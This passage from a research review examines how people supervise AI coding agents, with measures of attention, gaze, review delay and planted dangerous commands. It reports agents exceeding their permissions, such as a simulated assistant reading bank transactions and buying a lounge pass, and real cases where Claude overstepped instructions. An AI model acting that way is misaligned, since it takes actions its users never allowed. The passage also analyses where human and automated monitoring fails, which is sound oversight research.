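| Waits in which the person left the tab | 26 (46%) | 7 (11%) |
| "My attention drifted away" (median, 1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| "I understood what the AI was doing" (median, 1 to 7) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

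Each person worked under both conditions, in balanced order, so personal habits are unlikely to explain the difference between 35% and 13%. The 35% is a rough figure because it comes from 16 people who were thinking aloud on assigned tasks. A researcher's presence may have kept some of them on the page, and the low stakes may have made others more willing to leave.

The tab measure also misses a lot because it counts only other browser tabs. The log put time in other programs in a separate category and didn't cover phones. One participant said he used his phone while staying on the agent's tab because that kept the agent visible. Some of the time in other tabs was also spent on the task. For example, two people making videos opened another tab to think up a restaurant name or a logo.

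The side chat sits in the same tab as the agent. Someone who would otherwise have opened a new tab to plan the next step could do it without leaving, and the log would record this as staying. Many participants said they paid more attention to the side chat than to the code in the main window. The drop from 35% to 13% is therefore good evidence that people stayed with their task, but weaker evidence that they watched the agent. Their ratings of how well they understood the agent rose only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. Still, six participants said the side chat helped them notice unwanted choices while the agent was still running.

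With this involvement, the median rating of mental demand doubled. Participants liked thinking about the problem, but interpreting the suggestions and relating them to what the agent was doing took effort. Some felt they were always being pushed one step further ahead.

How much the page shows also affects how much people switch away. Without the side chat, they did so considerably more during the video tasks, where the page showed mainly a spinner until the clip was ready, than during the web tasks, where they could watch code accumulate. A high share of time away can therefore reflect a page with little to watch as well as a careless user.

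Watching an agent closely doesn't always help. Before their experiment, Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watch for errors, and one had caught an agent looking in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's running commentary hard to follow, and one regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

### Reading what the agent produced

Reading can be measured in finer detail than waiting. Eye trackers divide it into fixations, in which the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. Researchers add up the durations of the fixations on a section of code to get the time a person spent looking at it, and they measure how far the eye moves in each saccade.

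*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used both measures to test whether people read code differently when they think an AI wrote it. At Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, 32 software practitioners from 20 organizations each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. Some sections were labeled as generated by CodeForgeAI, a fictional tool, but people had written all of the code. Each section had the label for some participants and not for others, so a difference in reading would come from the label rather than the code.

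Participants looked longer at the labeled code. The difference was largest in a 25-line section, where the label added about 15 seconds of fixation time, or 60%. In a six-line section with nested conditions it added about 5 seconds, or 33%, and in very short sections it made no meaningful difference. The overall effect is roughly 40% more fixation time, with a plausible range of 9% to 75%, after converting from the statistical model's logarithmic scale.

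Saccades were about the same length with or without the label, at 85 to 110 pixels, or about four words. Khojah and colleagues treat short saccades as a sign of detailed reading and long ones as a sign of skimming, so they conclude that people spent more time on the labeled code but did not review it more thoroughly.

This conclusion goes somewhat further than the measurements. If the eye's jumps (saccades) stay the same size but the total time grows, the reader is either resting longer on each spot or rereading the code, and both could reasonably count as being more thorough. The meaning of short saccades is also disputed. *GazeCopilot* (Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis, 2025), which feeds gaze data to a coding assistant so that it can simplify code that developers find difficult, treats them as a sign of a struggling novice, because experts can jump between the important parts. The direct test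 would be to measure whether people found more errors, but Khojah and colleagues, who planted faults in the files, didn't score who found them.

The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants said they used the prompt in their review. Some went back and forth between the two to check that the code matched the prompt. Part of the extra time may therefore come from comparing the code with the prompt. Testing a label without the prompt would separate this effect from distrust of AI.

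An older comparison suggests the opposite. *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022) compared programmers working with GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as they typed, with programmers working alongside a human partner. Programmers made about 10% to 12% fewer fixations with Copilot, which the paper takes as a sign that they gave Copilot's code less visual attention. The difference in fixation length did not meet the paper's threshold for significance.

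The two results don't necessarily conflict. Khojah and colleagues kept the code the same and asked people to review it, while the Copilot study compared different code in different working situations. A human partner also gives a programmer reasons to look at the screen other than checking the code. People may well read AI code carefully when asked to review it but pass over it when it appears in the middle of their own work. The second situation is closer to how most people use a coding agent, although today's agents produce far more code at a time than Copilot did in 2022.

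### Recording gaze with a webcam

Khojah and colleagues used a dedicated eye tracker in a room with fixed lighting. A naturalistic study would have to record people at their own desks for weeks, and the obvious instrument is the webcam they already have.

*GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of this kind from the software company JetBrains. GazeAIDE runs inside a code editor and uses the webcam to estimate which lines a developer is looking at. The developer first looks at nine points on the screen so the software can correct its estimates, then at five more so it can measure the remaining error. A companion program in the browser does the same for conversations with an AI assistant, including earlier sessions with Codex.

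GazeAIDE stores "line visits", the periods when a person's gaze seemed to be on a given line, along with the text of the code at that moment. Storing the text is especially useful for studying agents because an agent may rewrite the file a minute later, and a line number alone would then point to the wrong code. The software stores no camera video or continuous record of eye position, which protects privacy, but the recordings can still contain sensitive code and conversations, and recording employees' gaze also raises legal questions.

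Because GazeAIDE discards the raw eye positions, a researcher who found that it had assigned visits to the wrong lines could not use them to correct the errors. IIHS still had the Volvo footage when it found errors in its staff's coding, so it could recode all of it.

Albarazi and colleagues report no accuracy figure or study with participants, and they note that nobody has yet evaluated whether the software finds the right line during natural reading. Tests of other webcam trackers give an idea of what to expect. Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026), in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, tested their employer's tracker, Chiasm, on 505 people using their own computers. Its gaze estimates were off by an average of 2.39 cm right after calibration, 3.18 cm on a second check with different dots, and 3.77 cm after a three-minute game that encouraged people to move their heads.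 In a matched comparison, the open-source tracker WebGazer was off by 4.51 cm and Chiasm by 2.18 cm. Glasses made Chiasm less accurate.

If a line of code is half a centimeter high, a vertical error of 2.4 cm is nearly five lines and one of 3.8 cm is more than seven. A webcam could therefore probably tell whether a reviewer looked at Khojah and colleagues' 25-line section, but not at their two-line one. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026), a review of webcam eye tracking, similarly concludes that the method gives valid results for large areas of the screen or for long fixations. A study that uses a webcam to calculate the reviewed share should count whole functions or screenfuls rather than lines. It would also need to recalibrate several times a day, since the error grew noticeably within minutes.

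### Cheaper signs of attention

Most data researchers could collect from thousands of people is much cruder than gaze: which window is in front, how far someone scrolled, which files they opened and how long they took to approve. The absence of one of these signs is usually more informative than its presence.

| Sign | If it is missing | If it is present |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's window in front | The person probably isn't watching | The person may be watching, or on the phone |
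| Changed file opened | The person probably hasn't read it, unless the changes appeared elsewhere | The person may have read it, or closed it at once |
| Scrolled to the end of the change | The last lines were never on screen | Every line was on screen, perhaps for an instant |
| Enough time between opening and approving | The person can't have read everything | The person may have read it, or gone to lunch |

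Khojah and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how long it takes to read code. Their participants' fixations totaled about 25 seconds on the 25-line section when it had no label, and about 15 seconds on the six-line one, or between 1 and 2.5 seconds per line. Even at the faster pace, reading 300 changed lines would take about five minutes. Someone who approved a change of that size 40 seconds after opening it read only a small part of it. The pace would vary with the person and the code, so a study would have to measure it for its own participants.

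Review time has to be measured from when the person opens the change, because the time since the agent submitted it includes waiting. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of agents' code changes in public projects during 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. The median time from the agent submitting a change to the person submitting a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. The longer times do not seem to reflect closer attention, since comments on specific lines fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest, and the share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%.

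Yu and colleagues think the changes simply waited longer in the queue. A change submitted at 20:00 and approved at 9:02 the next morning has a delay of about 13 hours, even if the reviewer looked at it for two minutes. They also think comments dropped because people were examining the code less. This is plausible, but the agents' code could also have improved and left less to comment on. Yu and colleagues found that approval of human-written changes did not rise over the same period, which makes general leniency unlikely, but they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code got better.

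Window focus has a similar problem with its unit. *Evolving with AI* (2026), which uses code editor logs to follow how developers' habits changed between 2022 and 2024, measures context switching by how often developers return to the editor from another window. This ignores how long they were away, so someone who leaves once for 40 minutes scores lower than someone who glances at a browser ten times for five seconds each. The other window could also be the agent's own, so a return to the editor may mean that the person has just finished watching the agent.

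### What counts as looking away

All of these measures need a rule for when a person should have been looking. In a car, the rule is simple because a hazard can appear at any moment. While an agent reads files or runs tests, there is often nothing a person needs to see right away. Counting all time away as inattention would make Park and colleagues' waiting stage look like negligence, although the developers treated it as a normal part of the job.

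A better rule would depend on how long a mistake stays easy to undo. Suppose an agent makes a bad edit at 10:05 while the developer is getting coffee, and she reviews it at 10:30, before anyone uses it. At most, she loses the 25 minutes of work the agent may have built on the mistake. If the agent had sent a wrong invoice to a customer at 10:05, she would have had to be there before it went out, and an absence of even a few seconds would have been too long. The equivalent of the two-second threshold for glances is zero for the invoice and, for the edit, the time until someone relies on the code.

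Under this rule, looking away would mean that nobody watched, approved or reviewed an action before it became hard to undo. Researchers would need to know where the person was looking, which actions are reversible and what the agent was allowed to do without asking. The rule covers harm but not wasted work, so the share of time spent watching would still help researchers study how quickly people notice that an agent is on the wrong track.

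### Why no measure has been tied to harm

Klauer and colleagues could link glances to crashes because the same recordings gave them the driver's gaze, the dangerous events and a baseline. Each of the agent studies lacks at least one of these. Pu and colleagues measured attention while people waited for the agent, but not damage. Khojah and colleagues measured reading, but not whether people found the faults. Yu and colleagues had no record of which approved changes later caused trouble. Tang and colleagues collected complaints about damage, but had no record of where anyone was looking.

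The closest attempt is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory experiment in which time spent on the task reliably separated the defects people caught from those they missed, but gaze did not. This may be because the experiment used general measures, such as fixations per minute, which describe how the eyes move but not whether the person looked at the faulty line or understood it. Understanding was less of a problem for Klauer and colleagues, because a driver who sees a stopped car usually knows what it means.

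Sample size is another obstacle. Hard-to-reverse damage is so rare that a study would need tens of thousands of sessions to collect enough cases, and calibrating webcams for that many is impractical. Only signs that software can log automatically would work at that scale. A sensible first step would be to record gaze and logs together for a few dozen developers and find out how often an opened file or a five-minute review meant that someone had read the code. Researchers could then look for harm in the large logs using the signs that proved reliable.

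## Whether people catch planted errors and dangerous requests

Serious damage is rare in ordinary use, so some experimenters plant an error or a dangerous request that every participant meets at a known moment. Whether the participant catches it directly measures supervision, and the experimenter can compare that result with gaze, time and confidence.

### Long watches and rare signals

Researchers have run experiments of this kind since the Second World War. British airborne radar observers missed more German submarines the longer they had been on watch, although they were well trained and had good reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the researcher Mackworth to study the problem. He had people watch a clock-like dial whose hand usually moved one step but occasionally jumped two, and he counted how many double steps they reported. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a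 chapter from the US National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. This was the first laboratory demonstration of the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time on watch. In many later studies, the whole decline happened within 20 to 35 minutes.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in Mackworth's observers, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. This is discouraging for AI products, which rely heavily on such urging. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that AI applications tell users to double-check the output but give them almost no means of doing it well. They recommend, among other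 things, that organizations rotate the people who oversee agents, which fits Mackworth's finding about breaks better than urging does.

Rare signals are harder to catch at any point in a session. In a 1969 experiment that the review describes, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds. The signal was a row with one slightly larger disk, and between 2% and 36% of rows were signals, depending on the condition. When signals were more common, people reported more of them, but they also reported more that weren't there. This suggests that people miss rare signals largely because rarity makes them reluctant to say they have seen one.

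The decline over time is harder to explain. People may report fewer signals because they can no longer tell them apart from ordinary events, have become more reluctant to report them, or aren't looking for part of the time. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs to know how often people raise false alarms as well as how many signals they catch. In the disk experiment, people's ability to tell the rows apart held steady over time, but a 1963 experiment with a clock task found that people became less able to tell signals from ordinary events. More recent work has questioned how much of the decline in reported signals comes from losing this ability.

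People also detect fewer signals when harmless events come faster, even if signals make up the same share of events. If this applies to AI agents, one that asks for approval every few seconds is harder to supervise than one that asks every few minutes.

### Drivers who looked and did not act

Mackworth's observers only had to notice something, but a driver also has to realize that the car won't deal with it. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) uses data from two Volvo test-track experiments, first published in 2018, in which 76 people each supervised a car for 30 minutes. A safety driver in the back seat played the part of the automation. The participants learned beforehand that the system had limitations, that they might have to intervene if there were objects in the lane, and that they had to watch the road throughout. After half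 an hour, the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The Volvo did not brake or warn the driver.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. All but one driver had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. By impact, about a third of the drivers who crashed had not put a hand on the wheel, and about half had not begun to steer. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference, since 9 of 30 crashed with the rule and 12 of 46 without it.

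The drivers who crashed seem to have expected the car to act. All 21 reported high trust in the automation's ability to handle the situation, and none of the 26 drivers with low trust crashed. But the drivers gave these ratings afterwards, and those who had just hit a garbage bag may have been inclined to say that the car should have stopped.

Gaze was more informative earlier in the drive. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the half hour before the object appeared. Measuring gaze only in the final seconds would not have shown this.

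None of the 76 people drove the same route manually, so the crash rate doesn't show how much the automation contributed. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant maneuver significantly later with the automation on than when driving manually. The study found only one difference in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, which according to the paper may have been due to chance. So most of the delay seems to have come after drivers saw the hazard.

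### One dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic ran the largest test of this kind with an AI agent before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

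Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

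The testers would have added little protection beyond the check. They refused 5% of the 116 commands it let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The 5% represents only six refusals, but the difference suggests that testers mostly caught the commands that were easiest to recognize.

Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed flat. This looks like a vigilance decrement, and in the longer sessions the dangerous command was at least as rare as the rarest signal in the disk experiment. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say whether the software chose the moment at random, or how often the testers refused harmless prompts. Without the second figure,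 we can't tell whether people became worse at recognizing danger, more inclined to approve, or simply stopped reading. (Claude Code users in general approve 97% of prompts, but they are different people doing different work.)

There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% refusal rate applies to developers at their own desks. Anthropic was testing its own product, chose the commands itself, and published the result in an announcement defending the new default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so approving a destructive command there was not necessarily careless, and the same person might well refuse it on a work computer. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Even if the real refusal rate were three times as high, people would still approve more than half of such commands.

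The 89% probably overstates how well the check works in practice. In March, Anthropic reported that an earlier version had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions at the company. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. That mistake is less likely with a planted command that has nothing to do with the user's request. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that switching to the check is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully.

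People can do much better when bad requests are common and easy to understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve or refuse every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. The figure rises to about 68% if we exclude a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people approved and many would probably welcome.

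Rarity alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of shell commands, and had already judged two examples of each of four kinds of action, so they knew what to look for. Results from another of Yan's groups also suggest that frequency has a limited effect. An automated reviewer approved eight actions for this group and passed on the other ten, including all seven bad ones. So 70% of the prompts these people saw were bad, compared with 39% for people who decided on everything, yet they blocked slightly fewer of the bad actions (53.9%). Frequency may matter mainly when bad requests are very rare, as they are in ordinary use of coding agents.

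A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four kinds of action, and then blocked only about 40% of the bad actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved two-thirds of the bad actions they were asked about. They saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but fewer prompts did not make them more careful. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. The three groups' ratings of how much control they had did not reliably differ, although their results did.

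### Errors that pass the available checks

Refusing a command takes one click, but finding a silent defect requires some idea of what might be wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore and MIT, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the provided checks and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the agent's code for totaling members' charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing one charge together with an equal refund would have revealed the error.

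People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable data (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the average depends heavily on which defects the team chose. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), people rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners in Python fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than others.

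Nearly everyone checked something. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 attempts got:

| What the person did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People made the other two fixes by reading and editing the code directly. More attempts failed at the second step than at any other, because people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. In five attempts, the person had the evidence in front of them but didn't understand what it meant. These cases most resemble those of the Volvo drivers who saw the object but didn't steer.

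A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, people fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9.1%), but those 11 attempts came from only six people, and one more success would have doubled the rate. Over the whole experiment, people fixed silent defects about as often before a visible failure as after one. Feedback may have had a longer effect. The share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after everyone had seen how their first-round solutions had done. The rise may also have come from people getting used to the tasks or learning to expect a trap.

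In the recordings, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they fixed it (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

Gaze from the smart glasses was much less useful. Overall, people made fewer fixations per minute when they fixed a defect than when they missed one (147 compared with 167). But the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute on the task they got right. The overall difference therefore probably reflects differences between people more than how they checked. Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not reliably separate successes from misses either.

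People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence ratings. The same 16 people rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task they got right. Differences between people's ratings were a poor guide to who had actually checked more.

Some of the difference in time may come from the repair. A person who finds a defect still has to correct it and test again, or wait while the agent does, and waiting adds to the time without typing.

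*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a task that involved no repairs, people took almost as long when they missed an error as when they caught one. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether a web-browsing agent's finished answers were right, and timing stopped when they gave a verdict. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They judged four with the ordinary log of steps and screenshots, and four with a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. With the ordinary log, people took 271 seconds on average when they caught an error and 252 when they missed one. With the new interface, they took 230 and 234 seconds. These differences are far smaller than those in the programming study, though a suggested limit of five minutes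 per answer may have compressed them.

The new interface raised the share of correct verdicts from 73% to 77%. But the published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the whole gain came from rejecting fewer right answers. People were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer with the new interface (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The new interface marked requirements as met based on the agent's own reasoning, so an error in that reasoning could appear as a green check mark. With 12 participants, the study can't rule out a modest real improvement, but the increase in confidence is a reason not to judge an oversight tool by how confident its users are.

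### Gaze as a stand-in for supervision

Gaze data can show that a person did not check the agent's work, but not that they did. The same is true of records of opened files and scrolled pages. The Volvo drivers looked at the object, but 21 still hit it, and a garbage bag in the lane is much easier to interpret than a missing subtraction. A reviewed share based on gaze is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how much of the agent's work a person checked.

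People can also look carefully at the wrong thing. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart. A participant read the log and believed it, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two. An eye tracker would have recorded the participant reading the log attentively.

Recordings would be more useful if researchers also coded what each check could have revealed. Dissanayake and colleagues did this by hand from messages, test inputs and video, and two coders agreed on 75% of a sample. They knew where the defects were, but in a naturalistic study researchers could do such coding only after a defect had surfaced. Researchers should also compare each person's checking with that person's own usual behavior, since gaze and self-ratings varied so much between people.

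Researchers could also plant prompts in ordinary work. Anthropic's method of changing only the text would be harmless on a developer's own computer, where the objection that testers had nothing to lose would no longer apply. If 50 volunteers each met one planted prompt a week for four weeks, there would be 200 in all. A refusal rate of 13.6% would mean about 27 refusals. The margin of error on that rate would be roughly five percentage points, or somewhat more because each person would contribute four responses. The planted prompts would have to be rare, because planting many would make the volunteers better supervisors than they were before. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who start with frequent signals go on detecting more of them even after the signals become rare.

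## Models of monitoring for delayed and parallel work

A developer with agents running in several windows must decide when to check each one. Researchers studying pilots and machine operators began modeling such decisions mathematically in the 1950s, and driving researchers later adopted some of their models. Applied to agents, the models show what a person would need to know to supervise well and how much of that an agent's log provides.

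### How often to look

John Senders asked people to watch four or six dials and press a button whenever a pointer passed a limit. The pointers moved unpredictably, some faster than others. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) assumes that a person attends to one thing at a time, so time spent looking at one dial is time not spent looking at the others.

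Senders borrowed his rule from signal engineering, where reconstructing a changing signal requires sampling it at least twice as often as its fastest component repeats. A dial pointer whose fastest component repeats 0.48 times a second therefore needs 0.96 looks a second. If each look takes 0.3 seconds, that dial takes up about 29% of the person's time. The total load is the sum of these percentages for all the dials, and above 100% the person can't keep up.

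People follow the rule only roughly. *On Senders's Models of Visual Sampling Behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) compares the original six-dial results, from a handful of people, with a replication with 86. The relationship was nearly the same in both: people looked at a dial about 0.2 times a second plus 0.6 times the dial's frequency. The fastest dial got about half the looks the rule requires, and the slowest got more than three times as many as required. With only four dials, people looked slightly more often than the rule requires.

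Senders didn't believe that people look at fixed intervals, because the best time for another look depends on what the last one showed. He compared the task to reading on a lawn while an infant crawls near a swimming pool. A sensible reader looks up sooner if the infant was close to the edge at the last look, was heading toward it, or is an active crawler. The same reasoning applies to a dial. Suppose the limit is 100 degrees and the person has just seen the 0.48-per-second pointer at 70. Under the assumptions Eisma and colleagues use, the chance that the pointer is past the limit is 3.6% after a tenth of a second. It peaks at about 24% after roughly half a second and then settles near 16%, because by then the old reading is almost no use for predicting the current one.

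Uncertainty can also grow while the display stays the same, because people forget. Senders and colleagues treat forgetting the same way as change in the thing observed. This applies to a developer who returns to an agent after an hour and has to work out what she asked it to do.

### What a road shows and an agent's log does not

*Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*, by Wickens, Goh and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 12 pilots flew a simulator while watching for other aircraft and reading back radio messages. The SEEV model, which came out of this line of research, predicts where people look from four inputs: how much a place stands out (salience), how hard it is to look there (effort), how often something new appears there (expectancy), and how much the information matters (value). One version multiplies salience, expectancy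 and value, then subtracts effort. It therefore predicts few looks at a place where almost nothing happens, however serious a missed event would be.

| Input | On the road | In an agent session |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Brake lights, or a car that grows larger in view | Prompts and error messages stand out, but a silent defect looks like any other text |
| Effort | A movement of the eyes or head | Finding the right window, then reading and understanding the work |
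| Expectancy | Speed, traffic and curves show how fast things are changing | New lines appear at much the same pace whether the work is right or wrong |
| Value | A collision is costly at any moment | The cost runs from nothing to severe, depending on the action |
| State at the last look | Distance to the car ahead, position in the lane | No visible distance from the next harmful action |

The last row, which comes from Senders's infant example, matters most. A hazard on the road has a position and a speed, and it usually approaches, so each look helps the driver judge how long the next one can wait. An agent can read files for nine minutes and then delete a folder with one command, and its log may look the same in the ninth minute as in the first. The last look therefore gives the person little help in timing the next one. Because agents present no continuous visible hazard, a model of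 how often to look lacks its main input.

Some problems develop gradually and visibly. An agent may run the same failing test for the sixth time or start working in the wrong folder, and a glance every few minutes can then prevent a lot of wasted work. How often such signs precede real harm is an open question. Researchers could study it by asking raters to read logs that end one minute before a confirmed harmful action, mixed with logs that end at random moments, and guess which were about to go wrong. If the raters did no better than chance, watching the log would offer little protection against that kind of harm.

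Even where there is something to see, people rely heavily on movement at the edge of their vision. *Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) repeated the dial task with 33 students. In half of the trials, the screen showed only a small circle around the point where the student was looking. In those trials, the students barely looked more often at faster dials, and the extra looks they gave for each unit of speed fell from 0.47 to 0.095. The share of limit crossings they caught fell from 46.8% to 31.1%. They also raised about half as many false alarms, so part of that drop came from pressing the button less readily. A developer whose agents run in hidden windows is in a similar position, except that the students knew there were always six dials to check.

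Even trained pilots can miss rare events in plain view. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, pooled the results of 25 cockpit simulations in which something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft appearing on the runway or a warning light coming on. Pilots missed 48% of the events that were a complete surprise and 29% of those that followed an earlier unexpected event. The comparison is rough because the simulations differed in other ways. In particular, many of the surprising events outside the window came from studies with a display that drew the pilots' eyes down into the cockpit.

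### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers use a simple formula to calculate how many robots one person can run. It is based on neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to get it going again.

*Number of robots = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Suppose an agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. The person can attend to three other agents while it works, so they can keep 12 ÷ 4 + 1 = 4 agents busy. If each agent needs 8 minutes of attention, the limit drops to 2.5. The person can then run two agents with time to spare, but with three, each agent would spend 4 minutes of every 24 waiting for its turn.

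These numbers are ceilings because they assume that the agents take turns perfectly. Senders and colleagues pointed out that sources of information can need attention at the same moment and then have to queue. Suppose that four agents still average 12 minutes alone and 4 minutes of attention, but that both times vary randomly (exponentially, in the standard queueing calculation). The person is then idle about 21% of the time, while on average 0.8 agents are waiting and only about 2.4 are running, instead of the 3 that perfect turn-taking would allow. Switching between agents also lowers the ceiling. If the person needs two minutes to recall what each agent was doing, interaction time rises to 6 minutes and the formula gives a ceiling of 3 agents.

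Interaction time is fairly easy to estimate from recordings, but neglect time is not. A log shows when an agent stopped, which may be long after its work stopped being acceptable. If an agent misunderstood the task in the third minute and ran until the twelfth, its true neglect time was 3 minutes, and the formula gives 1.75 agents instead of the 4 it gives for 12 minutes. Turning off permission prompts also lengthens the logged neglect time without making the agent more reliable. It is also unclear what counts as one agent, since one agent can start many others. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* describes a run in which 20 sub-agents started within 11 seconds.

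### Review as a queue

The robot formula assumes a robot stands still while the person is busy. An agent that submits its work for later review can start the next job immediately, so unreviewed work piles up.

Suppose agents finish five pieces of work an hour and each takes 15 minutes to review. A person who does nothing but review gets through four an hour, so the backlog grows by one piece an hour. After an eight-hour day it holds eight pieces, which would take two hours to review. If the agents keep the same pace for the 16 hours until the next workday, another 80 pieces will arrive.

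Work can wait a long time for review even when the reviewer is able to keep up. Suppose a review takes 15 minutes on average, review times vary widely, and pieces of work arrive at random. At three pieces an hour, the reviewer is busy 75% of the time, and a piece waits 45 minutes on average before its review starts. At 3.6 pieces an hour, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and the average wait is two hours and 15 minutes. A 20% increase in the agents' output therefore triples the average wait, so a mistake can go unseen for much longer.

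A reviewer can also clear a backlog by reading less carefully. If five pieces arrive each hour, cutting each review from 15 minutes to 12 would stop the queue from growing, and researchers could no longer see a problem from its length. A study of review therefore has to record when the agent finished each piece, when the person opened it, and when the person decided. Otherwise researchers can't separate waiting time from reading time, which was the problem with the slower reviews in public projects described earlier.

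### Time to discovery instead of time to take over

Takeover time in a car is the time between when a driver needs to act and when the driver has control. It matters because the driver can still prevent a crash. When a person opens an agent's finished work, the agent may have stopped hours ago and any harmful action has already happened, so how many seconds the person takes to respond hardly affects the outcome.

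A better measure is the discovery delay, the time from a harmful action to when somebody recognizes it. Suppose an agent deletes customer records by mistake at 2:00 a.m. The developer starts work at 9:00, reaches that job in her queue at 11:00 and notices the missing records at 11:10. The discovery delay is nine hours and ten minutes, made up of seven hours before she started work, two hours in the queue and ten minutes of review. Faster reading would barely shorten the delay, but putting jobs that delete data at the front of the queue would cut it by two hours.

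If she overlooks the deletion, the delay lasts until the consequences show, perhaps when a customer complains. Averaging these delays with those of actions caught at review can mislead. If reviewers find 40% of harmful actions after nine hours and the rest surface after 20 days, the mean delay is about 12 days, although no case took close to that long. Reporting the share found at review, and the delays for each group separately, would be more useful.

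The log records when the agent acted, so it gives the start of the delay between an action and the discovery of its harm, provided that someone can trace the harm back to the action. The time of discovery has to come from elsewhere, such as a complaint, a bug report or a restored file. Some harm hasn't been found yet, so the average delay over known cases is too short. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They use survival analysis, which counts such a patient as having lived at least that long. This doesn't work for undiscovered errors, because nobody knows that they exist. The expert review of random samples suggested earlier would give a rough idea of how many there are.

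### Oversight that weakens the overseer

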